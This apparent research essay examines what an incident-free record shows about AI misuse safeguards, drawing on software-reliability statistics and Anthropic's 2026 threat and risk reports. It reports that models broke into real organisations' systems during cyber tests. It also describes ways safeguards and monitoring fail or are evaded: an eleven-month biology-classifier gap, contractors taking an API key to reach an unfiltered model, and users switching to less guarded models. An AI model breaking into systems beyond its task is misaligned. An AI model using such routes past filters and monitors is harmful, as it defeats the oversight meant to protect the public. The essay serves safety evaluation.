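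The rule of three gives a similar result without assuming which rates are possible. It takes about 300 years without a disaster to put an upper bound of one per century on the rate. Four years without one, roughly the time since ChatGPT's launch, give an upper bound of 0.75 a year.

A short record does not show that the rate is high, either. After one clean year, the rule of three allows for up to three disasters a year. A developer that used three a year as its estimate for a $10 billion disaster would expect to cause $30 billion of damage a year and could never justify releasing anything new. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such upper bounds can backfire when people use them in further decisions, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

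A candid developer would use everything it knows. It knows something about how rarely people have attempted biological attacks, and it can test how much its model would help someone carry one out. Both kinds of evidence are probably more informative than one year without incidents.

### Counting conversations or counting attackers

Counting conversations instead of years makes the record look longer, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on attacks per year. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 billion conversations in a year, and none of them contributes to a biological attack. The upper bound is then 3 attacks per 100 billion conversations. If the chatbot handles another 100 billion conversations next year, the bound still allows for three attacks that year. The number of conversations cancels out, so the yearly bound would be the same with a thousand users or a billion.

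The count also gives every conversation equal weight, whatever its risk. Almost all come from people who would never build a weapon, and no number of their conversations can show what a trained microbiologist with a grudge could do with the model. If one conversation in 100 million comes from such a person, a random sample of 250,000, the size of Anthropic's September election sample, has a 0.25 per cent chance of including at least one.

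Only serious attempts by capable people count as trials of a safeguard. If ten such people tried to get dangerous help and all failed, the exact version of the rule would exclude only success rates above 26 per cent, and even a one in four chance of success would be frightening. A developer usually doesn't know whether there were ten attempts or none, and if nobody tried, the year without incidents didn't test the safeguard.

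Ordinary software has a mild form of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that when engineers speak of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for predicting its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. The differences between users are far greater with AI misuse, and the most dangerous users choose their requests to make the safeguard fail.

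Conversations also aren't independent tests of a safeguard. A person who finds a way past a filter may use it hundreds of times and share it, while a thousand users asking the same harmless question test the filter little more than one user would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor can't rule out dependence between test runs. If the assessor always takes the most pessimistic view consistent with their stated beliefs, a long enough run of successes can eventually lower confidence in the system. Few people would reason so pessimistically in practice, but the result shows how much the case for growing confidence depends on assuming that the tests are independent.

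### The limits of operational testing

Engineers had to consider carefully what a clean record proves when software began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They asked how much a system's failure-free running could contribute to showing that it meets such a requirement. Their model assumes that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer who starts out completely ignorant of that rate, the probability that a system which has run for a time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

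R(t) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for a year without failure therefore has an even chance of running another year without one, and only a 1 in 11 chance of running another ten. Engineers would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of running a billion more.

Nobody should apply this formula directly to biological attacks. It would imply that after a year without incidents, a model has a 50 per cent chance of contributing to an attack in the next year. People can reject that because they know how rare such attacks are, but their confidence then comes almost entirely from that knowledge rather than from the year without incidents. In Littlewood and Strigini's similar example, engineers who want an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for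 only a thousand, essentially have to believe the system can achieve the million before they start testing.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers watching a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

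AI developers can learn about common harms quickly because a popular model holds a vast number of conversations at the same time. Running more copies doesn't help much with a rare attack, because it doesn't increase the small number of people who might misuse the model.

Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a command and control system whose engineers tried to fix each fault after it caused a failure. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th, about 70 times. Improvement slowed because the faults that cause failures most often are found first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

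Developers who patch jailbreaks probably face something similar. They will quickly hear about the tricks that circulate on social media, and patching those will make the record look better. The remaining weaknesses may be ones that only a skilled and patient attacker would find.

The limit that these results place on claims about software reliability depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. Some people had taken the results to mean that no software could ever support a claim beyond a fixed level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, twenty years after they first submitted the paper. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate very long periods of testing, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulation and the program that judged its results.

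AI developers can likewise generate millions of simulated attacks on a filter. This is much better than waiting for real attacks, and it lets developers count how many trials tested the safeguard. However, the simulated attackers may not be as inventive as real ones, and running more simulations can't resolve that doubt.

### Building confidence in steps

Regulators can't wait a hundred thousand years to approve a new aircraft, but they can start with a more limited claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that on the first day a regulator needs confidence only in, say, the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole life of the aircraft type. If those months pass safely, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

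Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence such a procedure can justify, taking self-driving vehicles as their example. They used conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any evidence comes in, and few people can defend one in detail. The conservative version requires only a belief the assessor can justify, such as a 90 per cent probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The assessor then draws the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior distribution consistent with this belief would give.

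With that 90 per cent belief, a period of safe operation supports at least 94 per cent confidence that the system will run without a mishap for five times as long again. A short calculation reproduces the result. Let P be the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period anyway. The probability of surviving a further period k times as long is then

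R = (P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x)

The pessimist chooses the x that makes R as small as possible. A very dangerous system would almost certainly have failed already, and a nearly safe one will probably not fail later, so the worst case lies between them. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the worst case is a system that had about a 69 per cent chance of surviving so far, which gives an R of 0.94.

The record helps here, because without it the assessor could guarantee at most the original 90 per cent for any long period. But the result still depends mostly on the prior belief, as Bishop and colleagues' figures for other cases show.

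| Further safe operation, as a multiple of the past | Prior belief needed for 95% confidence | Prior belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |

Suppose a developer wants to use an incident-free period to justify running a system for a further fifth of that time. It can start out believing there is a 50% chance that the system has no dangerous faults. To justify a further period a hundred times as long, it needs to be about as confident before the record begins as it hopes to be at the end.

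The right-hand column matters more for catastrophes. A 94 per cent chance of no mishap means a 6 per cent chance of at least one. That risk might be tolerable for a dented bumper but is far too high for a pandemic.

The prior belief has to come from evidence other than the record, which for software might include a simple design, thorough code checks and extensive testing. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of zero dangerous faults is plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when an obstacle gets too close, but not for the complex machine-learning systems that drive a car in traffic. For the latter, an assessor can instead start from the belief that the failure rate is below some small number. If the assessor can vouch only for a rate below 1 in 1,000, the prediction would stay at 1 in 1,000 even after a billion safe trips, unless further tests justify a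 lower figure.

For an AI model, the corresponding evidence would be tests showing that it gives no meaningful help with the feared harm. If such tests make a developer 90 per cent sure of this, it can use a year without incidents to support a claim about the next few years. Anthropic could not have made this argument about Claude Fable 5 and biological weapons, because it believed that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. It would have had to be confident that nobody capable would try, or that its filters would stop them, and tests of what the model can do would not establish either claim.

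The method also requires the probability of a mishap to stay the same, so neither the system nor its use may change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to a vehicle that moves to new conditions, and finds that a longer record in the old conditions eventually stops adding confidence about the new ones. Mishaps must also be roughly independent, and somebody must notice them. A single mishap invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for a system that is supposed to have almost no mishaps.

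When use is growing, an incident-free record supports predictions over a shorter period. If a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, future operation reaches five times the past total in only about 1.45 times the length of the past period. Use of popular AI models can grow faster. If it doubles every year, future use reaches five times the past total in about 2.6 years, however long the record is.

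A developer can use the method to schedule a gradual expansion. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company has 80 per cent confidence that its self-driving car is about as safe as an average human driver, and wants 90 per cent confidence of no mishap during testing. It runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. By then it has 13 vehicle-months of experience, enough to justify another 39, or about 4.3 months with nine cars. A developer could widen access to a dangerous capability in a similar way, although counting users makes sense only if each new group contains the same kind of people as the last.

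Even careful prior beliefs can be wrong, and in the early days of a system that possibility dominates the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose makers are 99 per cent sure that it fails at most once in a billion uses. If they are mistaken, it might fail once in 1,000. The upper bound on the risk is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

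This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt, so lowering the claimed figure would barely change it. Safe operation reduces the doubt, but slowly. With 80 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the upper bound falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 uses without an accident.

For an AI developer, this means the chance of an error in its capability tests may matter more than their reassuring result. A benign record can help rule out a gross error, such as a filter that lets almost anything through, because such an error would usually cause visible trouble soon. It is much less useful for ruling out a weakness that matters once in ten years.

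### Rare harms and their warning signs

A developer can learn faster by counting events that happen more often than the disaster. Vehicle safety researchers distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as near misses. Suppose 100 serious attempts precede each biological attack on average, and the developer would see every attempt. At the higher rate in the earlier example, 0.1 attacks a year, it should see ten attempts a year. A year with no attempts would reduce the probability of that rate from 50 per cent to about 0.005 per cent, whereas a year with no attacks would reduce it only to 47.5 per cent.

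Bishop and colleagues note that, for vehicles, it is difficult to establish how the indicator relates to actual accidents. The same is true of biological attacks, because nobody knows how many attempts precede one, and the next attacker may not follow the usual route. In any case, a record that includes attempts is less likely to be clean. ChatGPT users reportedly made hundreds of requests for weapons and poisons. No known attack followed, but a developer could hardly call a year with that many requests uneventful.

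A developer can learn less from the absence of a harm when that harm is rarer or more severe. Severity lowers the break-even point, so it takes more years without an incident to show that the risk is below it. For the $10 million filter against a $10 billion misuse, the break-even point was 0.2 per cent a year. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is lower than that would take about 1,500 incident-free years without the filter. If the misuse would do $100 billion of damage, it would take about 15,000.

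## Was there no misuse, or was it blocked or missed?

Even a very long record without incidents can mislead a developer if a filter stopped every attempt, or if nobody would have noticed the attempts that succeeded. The number of incidents a developer observes is the product of four factors:

observed incidents = attempts × share that gets past the safeguard × share that leads to harm × detection rate

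The product is close to zero if any one factor is small enough. But a developer has reason to loosen the safeguard only if few people attempt misuse, or if attempts rarely lead to harm. The table shows four imaginary developers, each of which can expect to observe 0.1 incidents a year and so has about a 90 per cent chance of observing none in a given year.

| Why the record is clean | Attempts a year | Get past the filter | Lead to harm | Noticed | Harms a year with the filter | Harms a year without it |
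|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people try | 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The filter works | 200 | 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 40 |
| The harm is hard to carry out | 200 | 50% | 0.2% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nobody notices | 200 | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | 20 | 40 |

These developers have identical records. If few people attempt misuse, or if the harm is hard to carry out even with the model's help, removing the filter adds 0.2 harms a year, which may be acceptable if the filter blocks a lot of valuable work. If the filter is preventing the harm, removing it adds about 40 harms a year. A developer that fails to notice misuse is already contributing to 20 harms a year and should tighten its safeguards.

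The last column is accurate only if people would attempt misuse equally often without the filter. They might try more often, since people have little reason to ask a model for help they know it will refuse. A low number of attempts can therefore be an effect of the safeguard, in which case removing it is riskier than the table shows.

### The preparedness paradox

A safeguard that works also removes much of the evidence that it was needed, an effect known as the preparedness paradox. Its best-known statement comes from a case about voting. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain parts of the United States with a history of racial discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, partly because conditions there had improved so much. Justice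 Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that abandoning the requirement while it was working was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that the Act deserved much of the credit for the improvement. But he objected that if people could always attribute good behaviour to deterrence, the requirement would be immune from scrutiny however clean the record became. This is a good reply to anyone who defends a safeguard only by saying that it might be working. But Ginsburg also had evidence that states and localities were still attempting discriminatory changes, since federal officials had blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory between 1982 and 2006.

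An AI developer can look for the same kind of evidence by counting the serious attempts that its safeguards stop. In the table above, the developer with few attempts would block about one a year, and the one with the effective filter would block 199. Counting is harder for AI than for voting rules because AI filters also block many harmless requests. The total number of blocked requests is almost useless for measuring the threat, so somebody has to read a sample of them and judge which were serious.

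Even then, the reader may not be able to tell what the user wanted. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 distinct, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, without being certain that anyone intended harm. In one case, described by The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for a project to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic found signs that the project was for a military research body, but such work is dual-use.

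So people do ask for help with dangerous biology, and some of them hide what they are doing. The number who want a weapon could be anything from none to all 35. Anthropic also can't multiply the monthly figure by twelve to get a yearly total, because a long project would be counted in several months.

### The September 2026 threat report

These biology cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the detail is about cyberattacks. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, used Claude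 to steal companies' data and demand money not to leak it.

The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. The report's only case of misuse of any kind involving those models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

Anthropic noted that Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Attackers should be rare on these models if those safeguards work, but also if hardly anyone with bad intentions has tried to use the models. Anthropic's finding fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right.

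The distillation case is a small piece of evidence that rule-breakers did not stay away altogether. Someone willing to break Anthropic's rules got access to one of the guarded models, and filters for biology and cybersecurity would not have stopped them from collecting ordinary answers. This is consistent with the filters having stopped or discouraged other kinds of misuse, although one case is weak evidence.

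The difference between the models may also have more ordinary explanations. Because of its June release and suspension, the public could use Fable 5 on at most about 65 of the 274 days from the start of December to the end of August. Mowshowitz noted that relatively few users had adopted it. Anthropic also restricted suspicious accounts to older, weaker models such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, according to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. This would lead the company to find more misuse on those models.

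Anthropic chose the published cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not a complete count of misuse. To find out whether Fable's safeguards were holding back a real threat, it would help to know how many malicious requests they blocked and to have an estimate of how many they missed.

### Comparison with less guarded systems

Comparing a guarded model with a less guarded one can, in principle, separate a working safeguard from a low threat. Suppose two models attract the same number of attempts per user, their help is equally likely to lead to harm, and people are equally likely to notice. Those three factors then cancel out:

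incident rate on the guarded model ÷ incident rate on the other = share that gets past the guarded model's safeguards ÷ share that gets past the other's

If the less guarded model has 50 incidents per million users and the more guarded one has 1, the stronger safeguards are stopping about 98 per cent of the misuse that the weaker ones let through. If neither model has any incidents, either the threat is low or people are missing the misuse on both.

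Real models rarely match this closely. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic put lighter safeguards on older models such as Opus 4 because it judged them unable to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biology. The less guarded models are therefore also less capable. A serious attacker should normally prefer the more capable model, so finding attackers only on the weaker ones suggests that something kept them off the stronger one. That could have been its filters, its price or its suspension.

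Fable 5 and Mythos 5 avoid this problem because they are the same model with different safeguards. But they have different users. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A clean record on Mythos 5 would mostly be evidence that Anthropic had invited the right organisations.

Attackers can also move from one model to another. Leong reported that after Claude refused the chikungunya request, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Suppose 100 people want to misuse AI, and 50 start with each of two models. The guarded model turns away 45 of its 50, and they all switch to the unguarded one. An observer would find 5 misusers on the guarded model and 95 on the other, and would conclude that the safeguard lets through about 5 per cent of misuse, when it actually lets through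 10 per cent. The observer would also think the safeguard had prevented much misuse, even though all 100 people got the help they wanted.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the weakest safeguards, because users can train away the refusals and no company can see what they ask. If a capable open-weight model has circulated for years and no biological attack has followed, filters can't be the reason. That would be much better evidence of a low threat than finding no misuse of a heavily filtered model.

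It would still have weaknesses. The developer has no logs, so observers would learn only about attacks that came to light, and nothing about failed attempts. The open-weight model also has to be about as capable as the guarded one. ai.rud.is regards the open-weight GLM 5.3 as equal to Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, but this is a blogger's opinion, not a test result. Even if GLM 5.3 is that capable, it has not been available long enough to establish much about slow or rare harms.

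### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic once ran something like this comparison by accident. It pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on any of this traffic. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

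The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record of the requests that the classifiers would have flagged. For eleven months, the number of flagged conversations on these platforms was zero regardless of what the contractors typed.

The contractors were not an especially trustworthy group, either. Vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It thought that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in red-teaming, where people try to get harmful answers out of a model.

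Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had written on the platforms and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

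This is fairly reassuring, because the classifiers cannot explain the clean record. The contractors presumably still faced the models' trained refusals, but they had one important safeguard fewer than the public. If the review caught all misuse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6 in 100,000 on the share of contractors who misused the models.

That bound is less reassuring for a product with many users. On a service with 100 million users, 6 in 100,000 would be 6,000 people. The contractors also differ from the public. They had been hired to do particular tasks and presumably didn't know that the filters were off, so an attacker among them could have found the gap only by chance.

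Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, the company thinks substantial help with a biological weapon would take repeated use over weeks. Mowshowitz disagrees with this general view. He thinks an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few problems, in which case a single conversation could make a big difference.

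Another weakness of the review is that Anthropic's staff read every flagged transcript from ordinary contractors but only 30 from red-teamers. Anthropic thought an attacker could probably have obtained a red-teaming job as cover. If the 30 came from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, finding nothing wrong in them is still consistent with about 35 bad transcripts among the rest. Reading more might not have helped much, since a red-teamer's job is to write messages that look like an attacker's.

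It is also unclear how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed. About 95 per cent of what it flagged came from Anthropic's teams and the red-teamers, so it could evidently detect at least some requests of this kind. To estimate its detection rate, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful biology requests the red-teamers sent in total. If they sent 400 and Sonnet 5 found 378, the review was very good, but if they sent 4,000, it missed most of them.

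Anthropic found no concerning misuse but still raised its estimate of the risk. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that the rating for chemical and biological weapons went from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk very low while the gap was still open and had not considered the contractor platforms. The company said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

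This is good reasoning. The review made it less likely that anyone had exploited this particular gap, but Anthropic had learned that one of its most important safeguards could be off for eleven months without anyone noticing. Suppose it had put the chance of a hidden gap like this at 5 per cent before the discovery, and put the chance of another one at 20 per cent afterwards. Its estimate of the risk from hidden gaps should then be four times as high, even if the gap it found had done no harm.

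In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic about a problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use the models directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but learned about it only from the tip.

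Mowshowitz concluded from the contractor gap that if someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them rather than finding a jailbreak. Most tests of a filter measure how often it stops the requests that reach it, so they miss attackers who find a route without a filter.

Anthropic produced both the counts and the conclusion about the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the report, about models that act against their developers' intentions, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. For a later model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* proposed that outside assessors see all the non-public data behind Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological risk and publish their conclusions.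 The same arrangement would suit the contractor review, since an assessor could reread the 62 transcripts and a larger sample of the red-teaming transcripts.

### The effect of a low detection rate

A developer that notices only some incidents learns less from each quiet year. In the earlier example, where disasters happen at a rate of either 0.1 or 0.001 a year, one clean year with perfect detection lowers even odds on the higher rate to 47.5 per cent. If the developer would notice only 30 per cent of disasters, the chance of a clean year is e^(−0.1 × 0.3), or 0.9704, at the higher rate and 0.9997 at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate then falls only to

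0.9704 ÷ (0.9704 + 0.9997) ≈ 49.3 per cent

Ten years with a 30 per cent detection rate provide only as much evidence as three years with perfect detection. The table shows how quickly the record becomes useless as the detection rate falls.

| Detection rate | Probability of the higher rate after one clean year | Clean years needed to bring it down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.5% | about 30 |
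| 30% | 49.3% | about 100 |
| 10% | 49.8% | about 300 |
| 1% | 49.98% | about 3,000 |

A detection rate of 30 per cent can make sense even for a disaster as obvious as a pandemic, because people could easily overlook the model's part in it. Investigators might never identify the attacker, or might identify him without finding out which chatbot he had used. In either case, the developer would have no record of the misuse.

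The table also assumes that the developer knows its detection rate. If the monitoring may not be working at all, even an endless clean record can prove only so much. Suppose a developer sees a 50 per cent chance that misuse is common enough to cause about nine alerts a year, and an equal chance that there is none. It also sees a 5 per cent chance that its monitoring has been off all along without anyone noticing. After a year without alerts, the probability that misuse is common falls to about 4.8 per cent. Further quiet years will barely lower it, because misuse could now be common only if the monitoring is off, and in that case there would be no alerts anyway. Meanwhile, the chance that the monitoring is off has nearly doubled, to about 9.5 per cent, so a long period without alerts is a reason to check that the monitoring works.

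Monitoring that works can still miss most of what happens, because developers can't examine everything closely. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitoring of its internal traffic covers all requests of some kinds but only 0.2 per cent of others. This system looks for misbehaving models, not users, but the same arithmetic applies to both. A random sample of 0.2 per cent has a 0.2 per cent chance of including a single dangerous request, and about an 86 per cent chance of including at least one of a thousand. Sampling at that rate would therefore probably detect persistent misuse, but it would almost always miss a user who needed only one answer.

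The sampled requests then go through further checks. Mowshowitz notes that a second stage in the same system reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases discards most of the real problems. Some such filter is probably necessary, since reviewers can read only about 50 cases a week. If the second stage discards problems at random, persistent misuse will still show up eventually. Regularly discarding the same kind of problem would be more worrying.

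Some misuse can't be recognised from a single request. Anthropic says that people have used a customer's stolen account or key to attack that customer, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is another reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. A user who spread a project over a year might still escape notice, because no more than a month of it would be on file at any time.

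### Delay and harm that happens offline

A record can also be clean because the harm has not happened yet. If the delay between getting help with a pathogen and carrying out an attack averages three years and follows an exponential distribution, about 15 per cent of the attacks that a model assisted in its first year will have happened by the end of that year. After four years, about 45 per cent of the attacks it assisted over the whole period will have happened. So if people would eventually trace 30 per cent of attacks to the model, they would have traced only about 4.5 per cent of those it assisted in the first year by the end of that year.

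Mowshowitz suggests that such an attack may also be delayed because very few people want to carry one out, and most people who could do something never get round to it. He therefore expects the first attack would come well after models had made one possible. If he is right, the first years after a model becomes dangerous will be about as quiet as the years before.

Failures, like attacks, can be discovered late. Anthropic took eleven months to find the contractor gap, and almost a year passed after GPT-5's release before a newspaper revealed the dangerous answers it had reportedly given. In either case, a developer that relaxed its safeguards after six clean months would have relied on a record that later turned out to be wrong.

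How much a developer can see also depends on where the harm takes place. The attackers in Anthropic's threat report used Claude to run their operations, so the company's records contained much of the attack itself, including the names of targets and the stolen data. Anthropic could establish that the attackers were criminals or spies. In the biology cases, it saw questions, drafts and research plans, but any experiments took place in laboratories it could not observe. This is probably why it could describe the cyber operations in detail but could not say whether the biologists meant any harm.

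A clean record is weaker evidence of no misuse for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, even when the developer monitors both equally well. For biology, the record has to include findings from outside sources such as police, intelligence agencies and public health authorities. They may not share what they find or ask which AI model a suspect used.

### Planted test cases

A developer can measure how well its monitoring works by having testers send realistic dangerous requests, without warning the people who run the monitoring, and counting how many the system catches. If it catches 30 out of 100, the detection rate for requests of that kind is probably between about 20 and 40 per cent. The developer can then use this estimate in its calculations instead of a hopeful assumption.

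*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's disclosures, recommends regularly testing filters with known violations and treating any that the filters miss as a sign that the safeguard has failed. It also recommends keeping logging separate from blocking, so that no single switch can turn off both. Both measures are simple, and together they would very probably have shortened the contractor gap. A weekly test on the contractor platforms should have exposed the gap within days.

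But the tests would have had to run on those platforms. A test on Anthropic's public product could have succeeded every week for eleven months, because the setting that disabled the classifiers applied to the contractors' traffic. A developer therefore needs to send test cases through every route people can use to reach the model, including those it doesn't consider risky. Anthropic's February report had left out the contractor platforms.

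Anthropic's own teams and the red-teamers had produced more than 1,100 of the transcripts that Sonnet 5 later flagged, and these could have served as test cases for the classifiers. Working classifiers would presumably have caught many of them at the time, but apparently nobody compared what the testers had sent with what the classifiers had logged.

Developers also need to test how many incidents their retrospective searches miss. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models in cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It had not noticed them until similar events at OpenAI prompted the review. Rep. Casar's office asked in a letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three were the only ones. Anthropic could give a better answer if it hid a few dozen artificial break-ins among the runs and checked how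 many the review found.

Like simulated attacks, planted requests may be less inventive than real ones, so a detection rate of 90 per cent on them may greatly overstate the rate for real misuse. A developer can get a second estimate by comparing two independent ways of finding real misuse. Suppose classifiers identify 40 malicious accounts, tips from outsiders identify 20, and 8 accounts appear on both lists. The classifiers found 8 of the 20 accounts that outsiders reported, which suggests that they catch about 40 per cent of malicious accounts and that there are about 100 in all. The estimate of 100 will be too low if the most careful attackers avoid both classifiers and informants, as they probably do.

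Neither method covers harm that happens offline. Testers can send a dangerous question to see whether it triggers an alarm, but they can't stage a biological attack to see whether investigators would trace it to a chatbot.

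## Does experience with one model hold for the next?

Even a developer with excellent monitoring learns only what people did with the models it has already released. A decision to loosen a safeguard usually involves a newer model and users who have had more time to learn. How well the old record predicts what those users will do depends on why it contains so little misuse.

### How a record goes out of date

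The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking skill partly with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

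If nobody had ever used Opus 4.6 to take over a company's network, the reason might have been that the model tended to get stuck halfway, which would no longer hold for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulation was easier than many real attacks because the network had no active defenders or security monitoring. But this matters less for comparing the two models, since both attempted the same simulation.

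A record can become outdated even without a new release. In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. A developer that records incidents by model name may therefore be mixing experience from weaker and stronger versions.

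AISI estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a one-year record spans three doublings, so the newest models can complete tasks eight times as long as the models at the start of the record could. Only the last four months of experience come from models that can complete tasks at least half as long as the newest models can.

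Users also get better at using the same model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may eventually get out of it, partly because people keep improving scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. Attackers also exchange methods, so a filter that stops nearly every jailbreak known in January may stop a much smaller share of those known by December, even if nobody has changed the filter or the model.

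### The people an old rule kept away

Loosening a safeguard can itself make the record out of date, because the old safeguard affected who tried to misuse the model. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a model, and each tries only if the chance of success multiplied by the value they place on it exceeds the effort. If the filter lets 5 per cent of attempts through, only people who value success at more than 20 times the effort will try. Suppose 20 people do, and one succeeds.

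The developer now relaxes the filter so that half of all attempts get through. Its logs show 20 attempts, so it expects ten successes. But trying is now worthwhile for everyone who values success at more than twice the effort. If 300 people do, 150 will succeed, 15 times the developer's forecast. These numbers are invented, and the error would be small if the old rule had deterred hardly anyone. But the developer can't tell from its logs how many people the rule deterred, because the logs contain no attempts by them.

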